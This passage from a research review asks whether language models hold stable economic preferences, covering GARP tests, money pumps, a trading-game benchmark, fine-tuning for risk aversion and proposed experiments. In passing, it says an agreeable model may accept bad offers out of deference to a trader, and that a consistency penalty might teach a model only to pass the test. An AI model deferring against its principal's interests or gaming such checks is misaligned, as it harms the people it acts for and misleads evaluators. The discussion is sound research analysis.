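Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025) has the title that comes closest to describing a live test. They consider language models' vulnerability to these schemes a growing safety concern because people increasingly use models as agents for tasks such as negotiation. But their abstract describes a way to repair inconsistent answers and mentions no live trades. According to Andrews's summary, they found that incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences in language models are directly exploitable. This is also a claim about the schemes a trader could build from the models' answers.

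Their proposed repair is a "rationality layer" between the model and the outside world. For probabilities, the layer samples many answers and derives a coherent set from them. For preferences, it treats the sampled answers as votes and looks for cycles in the majority results. It then repeatedly divides the options into groups, keeping as many of the majority preferences between groups as possible, until it has a ranking without cycles.

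A model with this layer could be safe from a money pump without having stable preferences of its own, because the ranking would come from the voting rule. If the layer built one ranking and kept it, a trader could gain nothing by changing the wording later. The protection could fail if the layer collected new votes for every offer, because a change of format could then produce a different ranking, even though each ranking would be free of cycles.

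As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers gave a language model goods and money, offered it a full cycle of trades, and recorded whether it paid to end up with the goods it started with. Cook and colleagues' job-search task involved a sequence of decisions, and models sometimes accepted a wage below their benefit, but that was a single bad decision rather than a cycle of trades.

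Losses calculated from separate answers could overstate what a trader would gain. A model might notice that it was about to buy back something it had just sold, and Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard money pump. The effect of seeing earlier answers also suggests that the losses are overstated, at least for probabilities. Models lose this protection between conversations, so the calculated losses are probably most relevant to agents that deal with many customers in separate sessions.

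Trading tests could also understate how stable a model's preferences are. A model that tries to be agreeable might accept a bad offer that it would have rejected if asked neutrally about its preferences. The loss would still be real, but it would come from the model's deference to the trader, and its ranking of the goods might not have changed.

### Losing at a trading game

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) had models make sequences of bids and trades in an adapted card game. Four players collect sets of four animals through auctions and hidden offers, and a player's score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by the number of those sets. Seven inexpensive models, all at a low reasoning setting, played 242 games against one another and against three simple programs.

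One program, TrackerAgent, kept count of the cards and estimated how much money its opponents had. It ranked above six of the seven models, though its lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was too small to be meaningful. SetRaceAgent, which pursued complete sets at almost any cost, ranked above five models. Only Gemini 3 Flash was clearly better than all three programs.

The table lists the players from strongest to weakest. The programs are in italics.

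| Player | Auctions with a bid above its own cash | Bids that raised its own leading bid | Typical points per coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00% | 21.7% | 1.77 |
| *TrackerAgent* | 0.00% | 58.7% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35% | 6.8% | 1.46 |
| *SetRaceAgent* | 0.00% | 67.0% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43% | 4.8% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.49% | 75.4% | 0.70 |
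| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.47% | 74.6% | 0.74 |
| *EconomyAgent* | 0.00% | 59.6% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87% | 9.1% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.20% | 78.5% | 0.23 |

In this game, a player overbids when it bids more money than it has. As a penalty, everyone sees the player's cash and the auction starts again. An overbid is a mistake, but it doesn't reveal a preference between things the player could afford, so GARP doesn't apply to it. A player with completely fixed preferences could overbid because it had lost track of its money.

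Müller and Müller acknowledge this possibility. The programs worked with exact, structured data, while the models had to read descriptions of the game and remember what had happened. The prompts also included no reminder to check their cash before bidding. Müller and Müller still favour poor reasoning as the underlying cause, but a model could reason poorly about how to win and still have a stable preference for winning.

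The same card can be worth very different amounts at different times, so paying a high price for one doesn't show unstable preferences either. Suppose a player has sets of sheep, goats and pigs, worth 250, 350 and 650. Its score is the total value of the sets times the number of sets, which is 1,250 × 3, or 3,750. A set of geese is worth 40, but completing it would raise the score to 1,290 × 4, or 5,160. The last goose is therefore worth 1,410 points to this player, and perhaps nothing to a player with no other geese. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash paid far more than the face value of a set to complete it, and gained about 1,800 points.

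In most auctions, bidding against oneself is a clearer waste. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which no one else was bidding. The Müllers list such spirals among the failures the programs didn't show, but by their own figures the programs raised their own leading bids 59% to 67% of the time. An auction in this game ended only when every bidder passed in the same round, so a leading player had repeated chances to raise. The Müllers concede that they can't tell whether a model mistook its own bid for a rival's or raised deliberately because it wanted the card.

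Every model was also told to maximise its expected score, so differences in results mostly reflect how well the models pursued that goal. Gemini 3 Flash's success is therefore not evidence of stable preferences outside the game. TrackerAgent came second by following a few fixed rules, so a player can score well without having any preferences about cattle.

### GARP scores and trading losses in the same model

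No published study appears to have measured a model's GARP score and then its losses in a series of trades. Andrews's review covers budget tasks and Dutch books separately and cites no study that connects them.

Chen and colleagues calculated the money pump index for GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same answers that gave the model its GARP scores. The two measures therefore have to agree to some extent, and the index doesn't connect those scores to what the model would do if someone offered it a trade.

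Comparing results across studies doesn't help much either, because the studies mostly used different models. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on budget tasks, the Müllers used DeepSeek v3.2 and the preference-reversal experiment used DeepSeek V4-Pro. Gemma 4 31B is one of the few models tested in more than one study. Its attitude to risk hardly changed across Buchanan and Foster's three wordings, which made it one of the better candidates for a stable preference. Yet in Filbry and colleagues' separate chats, its estimates of the chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 and below $140 were 70% and 80% respectively. So a model can have a steady attitude to risk and still hold beliefs that a trader could exploit, but neither result measures GARP consistency or shows the model accepting a trade.

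Even if researchers took both measurements, a simple correlation between them across models would not show which account is right, because general ability could improve both results. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the models with more coherent probabilities were also better forecasters. Andrews cites work in which training a model to forecast more accurately made its probabilities more coherent, although it wasn't trained for coherence. A more capable model might likewise score higher on GARP and spot more bad trades without having a more stable ranking of outcomes.

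## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

Giving one model the same decisions in several formats is more informative than comparing models of different ability. A model with a stable preference should reach the same outcomes in every format, while one that relies on familiar formats should not.

These experiments can show whether a model's choices depend on what it will get or on how the prompt describes the options. They cannot separate a stable preference from a learned formula that the model applies correctly everywhere, because both lead to the same choices.

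### One GARP test for many wordings

Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and checking all the answers together. For a budget task, researchers could state prices as units per point in some rounds and points per unit in others, then calculate a single CCEI across all rounds.

A model that splits its points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt, for example, would score 1 in either format alone but not in both together:

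| How the prompt states prices | Prices in points | Points spent | Bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per unit | (1, 9) | 10 and 90 | (10, 10) | 78 |
| Units per point | (1.6, 6.4) | 80 and 20 | (50, 3.125) | 80 |

In each round the model could have bought the other bundle for less than 100, so the pooled CCEI is 0.80. The stable-preference account predicts a pooled score about as high as the separate scores. The learned-economics account predicts a lower one, unless the model has a formula it can apply in both formats.

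Using the same budgets in every wording would create exact ties in cost, and the CCEI can miss violations that involve such ties. Researchers could therefore compare the chosen bundles directly where budgets repeat, and calculate the pooled CCEI from choices made at new prices for each wording.

The main confound is the number of rounds, since 100 rounds offer more chances for a contradiction than 25, even if wording has no effect. The right comparison is with 100 rounds in a single wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used a similar control, running each prompt three times to see how often answers changed under identical wording.

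A high pooled score could still come from a model that puts half its points into each good without using the prices, because those choices satisfy GARP in any wording.

### Three goods in a disguised setting

Simple spending rules are easy to spot when some of the goods are useful only in pairs. For example, a model could be asked to restock a mountain hut with left gloves, right gloves and firewood from a supplier's list, in a prompt that never mentions budgets or preferences. A model that chooses goods for their use should buy equal numbers of left and right gloves, while one that spends the same sum on each good will buy unequal numbers whenever their prices differ. The list should state prices both per unit and as units per dollar, because a model that splits its money in proportion to per-unit prices will buy equal quantities of everything, and so will match the gloves whether or not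 it takes their use into account.

Researchers could disguise a budget task with three goods, including firewood, and compare the model's choices with those it makes in an ordinary budget task with the same goods. The amount spent on firewood is better evidence of the model's own preferences because there is no obvious right amount. The stable-preference account predicts the same trade-off in both tasks. If a familiar format triggers the model's consistency, the disguised task should produce more GARP violations or a different trade-off.

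The main confound is that disguising the task can change the outcomes. Cook and colleagues' currency trade, for example, changed who would benefit from generosity. The hut, its visitors and the use of the supplies should therefore be the same in both versions.

A three-good task can also detect longer cycles, and a portfolio experiment examined by Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) in *GARP-EFM* provides a human benchmark for it. In that experiment, 154 people each faced 50 budgets. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870.

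### Checking whether the model misread the prices

A model that buys (225, 25) in one format and (75, 75) in the other may have a stable preference but have misread one of the prompts. Researchers could test this by asking it to choose between the two bundles, stated as final amounts with no prices. They could also repeat the budget task with a list of what each split of the points would buy.

If the model misread a prompt, it should choose the same bundle in every direct comparison, and its allocations should move towards that bundle once the prompt states the results. If it has only a rule for dividing points, its direct choices may match neither allocation, or may change with the order of the bundles. Adding a few units to the bundle it chooses less often would show whether the model is nearly indifferent.

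A comprehension check can alter the behaviour it is meant to explain, because asking a model to calculate what its points will buy may prompt a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. A model can also calculate correctly when asked but not use the result when it chooses, as GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done. Researchers could measure the effect of the check by asking for the calculation before the choice in half the runs and after it in the other half.

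### Live trades that switch format

The format-switching pump described earlier could be run as an experiment. Each model would first take the budget tasks and receive a score for each format and a pooled score. It would then be given some goods and money, and a trader would offer it a series of swaps. The trader would keep to one format in half the runs and switch formats between offers in the other half.

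The stable-preference account predicts that switching formats will not change the model's losses. The learned-economics account predicts larger losses when the format changes, including for models with near-perfect scores in each format separately. It also predicts that the models whose pooled scores fall furthest below their separate scores will lose the most.

An agreeable model might accept any offer, so the trader should sometimes propose a plainly bad swap, such as giving up one unit of each good for nothing in return. The experiment should measure how much more a model loses when the format switches than when it stays the same.

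A model that remembers its earlier trades may refuse to complete the cycle, so the experiment should include runs in which each offer is made in a new conversation, with a statement of what the model currently holds.

### Testing models with a known preference

All four designs would be easier to interpret if researchers first tried them on a model whose preference they had set themselves. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, meaning that they adjusted the model's weights with further training. For each pair of portfolios, the training target for the gap between the scores of the two answers was

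κ(Δμ − β\*ΔR)

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², β\* is the chosen level of risk aversion and κ sets how strongly the model should favour the better portfolio. On pairs that were not in the training data, the fitted risk aversion was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045.

Buchanan and Foster compared two training objectives. The later objective also directly penalised favouring a position, cyclic preferences, and changing the odds between two options when a worse third option appears. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect score.

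| Target β | Training objective | Fitted β | Identical options | Extra option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Earlier | 0.0001 | 0.606 | 0.355 |
| 0.0001 | With added penalties | 0.0001 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | Earlier | 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.587 |
| 0.0045 | With added penalties | 0.0046 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

The earlier objective produced the right attitude to risk, but an irrelevant option still affected the models' choices. The added penalties mostly fixed that, though five of 120 sets of three comparisons then formed a cycle for the higher target. Because the training targeted several of these properties directly, the high scores show that training can produce them, but don't show that they follow from having a preference.

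Buchanan and Foster report results on reworded prompts only for the untuned models, so it is unclear whether the trained preference would survive a new format. It might not, since presenting the same numbers as a compact list almost eliminated the untuned Llama's risk aversion.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, come closest to answering the question. They trained four Qwen and Gemma models towards the utility function −exp(−0.01*x*), where *x* is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it prefers a certain $40. It would still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

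Dhoot and colleagues trained some versions of the model directly on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. They trained others to match the answers that a copy of the model gave to open-ended decisions when its prompt described a risk-averse character. They then changed the format by placing the decision inside a longer task, requiring a tool call, replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", or removing the list of options.

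The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the choice that fitted the target utility 90% and 95% of the time on average across these four tests. The benchmark-trained versions did so 46% to 57% of the time. Without a list of options, they often answered in the template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble. On the Gemma models, however, the benchmark-trained versions did at least as well as the character-trained ones.

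The Qwen figures may overstate the benefit of character training, because they come from the best of 12 versions of each model. A model that always chose the cautious option would also do well on the four tests. A fifth test used gambles near the point of indifference to check for this, and the character-trained version of Gemma 4 31B was too cautious on every one, so it had not learned how much risk to avoid.

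A preference can also carry over only partly to new questions. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models mainly on financial lotteries, then gave them a questionnaire about five kinds of risk. The trained attitudes were clearest in the financial answers and much weaker in those about health, ethics, recreation and social life. People's attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life, so this doesn't show that the preference was tied to a format. A fair test should therefore change the wording but keep the kind of risk the same.

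Researchers could build two controls from one model by training one copy to maximise a single utility function across many formats, and another to follow the numbers in the prompt regardless of what they mean. A test that can't distinguish these copies wouldn't be useful on a model whose preferences are unknown.

### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a training penalty as well as a score. A model with a CCEI of 0.95 would incur a penalty of 0.05, and it would be trained to reduce that penalty alongside its other objectives. People don't need to supply correct answers, because the penalty measures contradictions among the model's own choices.

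This could produce real coherence because a model with no GARP violations chooses as if it had a utility function, and the developer doesn't have to decide which one. Andrews would include many contexts and describe each problem in several ways, and suggests having a second model search for problems where the first model's choices contradict each other. A rule that worked in only one format would become harder to maintain as the search widened.

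The penalty may only teach a model to pass the test, because it would also be zero for a model that learned to put half its points into each good, and more budgets or paraphrases would not expose this rule. Andrews acknowledges that a coherent model could have any objective, and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals, which might steer a model away from such a rule.

A stable preference is one possible explanation for a high CCEI in a model that hasn't been trained on the penalty. If the model has been trained on it, that training is enough to explain the score, so only tasks outside the training could provide new evidence.

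Ordinary training may already push models in this direction. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026), standard training on human feedback scores answers with a reward model whose assumptions about pairwise comparisons are stricter than GARP. But a consistent reward model doesn't guarantee that the language model it trains will choose consistently. The survey found no GARP tests of models trained with newer methods that relax those assumptions.

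Aguiar and Kashaev instead trained a model on choices that were consistent by construction. The model, Amazon's Chronos-2, forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each with 50 choices among three goods, by drawing random bundles and keeping only those that caused no GARP violation. They then gave the trained model 35 choices by each of the 154 people in the portfolio experiment, and it predicted the next ones.

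The trained model's prediction error was 31% lower than the untrained version's for the next choice, and 17% to 18% lower over the next five, ten or 15 choices. Over ten choices, predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people, although most of them violated GARP. This favours the view that such training teaches something general, because it improved predictions for real people whom the model had never seen.

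But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of GARP. The simulated shoppers had the same budget and the same number of goods and rounds as the real people, so Chronos-2 may have benefited simply from seeing how budgets and prices work. Training another copy on random bundles from the same budgets, without removing GARP violations, would test this. Forecasting other people's choices is also different from having preferences. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest checking whether the model's forecasts themselves satisfy GARP, but don't report doing so.

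They also criticise Andrews's penalty because it could interfere with training in unexpected ways and someone has to decide how heavily to weight it. They cite evidence that the CCEI is sensitive to how researchers measure it. Their method avoids the penalty, but it can't show whether a language model trained on consistent choices would make consistent choices of its own.

A better experiment would be to train a language model on allocation tasks in some wordings, then test it on new wordings, direct choices between bundles, and live trades. If the training made the model's choices more coherent overall, the model should lose less in the trades even though it never practised trading. If the training only taught the model how to do allocation tasks, the improvement should be largely confined to those tasks.

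### How much a utility function could fit anyway

Several of these tests involve fitting a utility function to a model's choices. A good fit is weak evidence if the function could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measure this flexibility. They simulate many possible patterns of behaviour that meet some basic conditions, fit the method in question to data from each, and calculate

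restrictiveness = average error of the method / average error of a simple baseline

A value near 0 means the method can fit nearly any of the simulated patterns, and a value near 1 means it does little better on them than the baseline. A second measure, completeness (unrelated to the axiom of that name), is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the method achieves on real data. An informative theory scores high on both because it fits what people do and would not have fitted much else.

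Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measures to data on the sums of money that 179 people considered as good as playing various lotteries. A version of prospect theory with three adjustable parameters had a restrictiveness of 0.123. Fixing one of the parameters raised this to 0.584 and hardly changed the fit to the real data. The simpler version's fit is therefore much better evidence for the theory behind it.

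They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write programs to predict people's answers. When it wrote a program without running any code, completeness was 0.988 and restrictiveness 0.328. When it could run code and revise its work, completeness was 0.989 and restrictiveness 0.025. The two methods were about equally accurate on the real data, but the second could have fitted almost any of the simulated patterns.

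These programs predicted people's choices, so they aren't evidence about Claude's preferences, but the same check would help with utilities fitted to language models. Mazeika and colleagues' method gives each of 500 outcomes its own average and variance, so it can fit any ranking without cycles. Buchanan and Foster's function has only two main parameters and probably rules out more patterns of choice. But counting parameters isn't enough, because Fudenberg and colleagues found that a theory with fewer parameters fitted the real data better than one with more.

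The most useful comparison is between one utility function fitted to all formats and a separate function fitted to each. Separate functions could fit a model that follows a different rule in each format, so their success would not favour either account. A single function is a stricter test because it has to fit every format. If the model has stable preferences, the single function should predict new choices almost as well as the separate ones, but if the model is applying learned economics, the single function should be clearly less accurate when the format changes the rule.

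The result would depend partly on which patterns the researchers simulated. Fudenberg and colleagues checked this by changing the mix of simulated patterns and the way they generated them. Their main comparisons held up, but their finding about the relative importance of two prospect theory parameters was less secure.

Their second application, to shoppers choosing among products, shows why a good fit to past choices isn't enough. On simulated markets, a more elaborate model of demand matched the products' market shares better than a simple one, reducing restrictiveness from 0.183 to 0.140. But it was worse at capturing how one product's price affects sales of the others, and restrictiveness on that measure rose from 0.267 to 0.416. A utility function fitted to a language model's choices should therefore also have to predict how those choices change at new prices.
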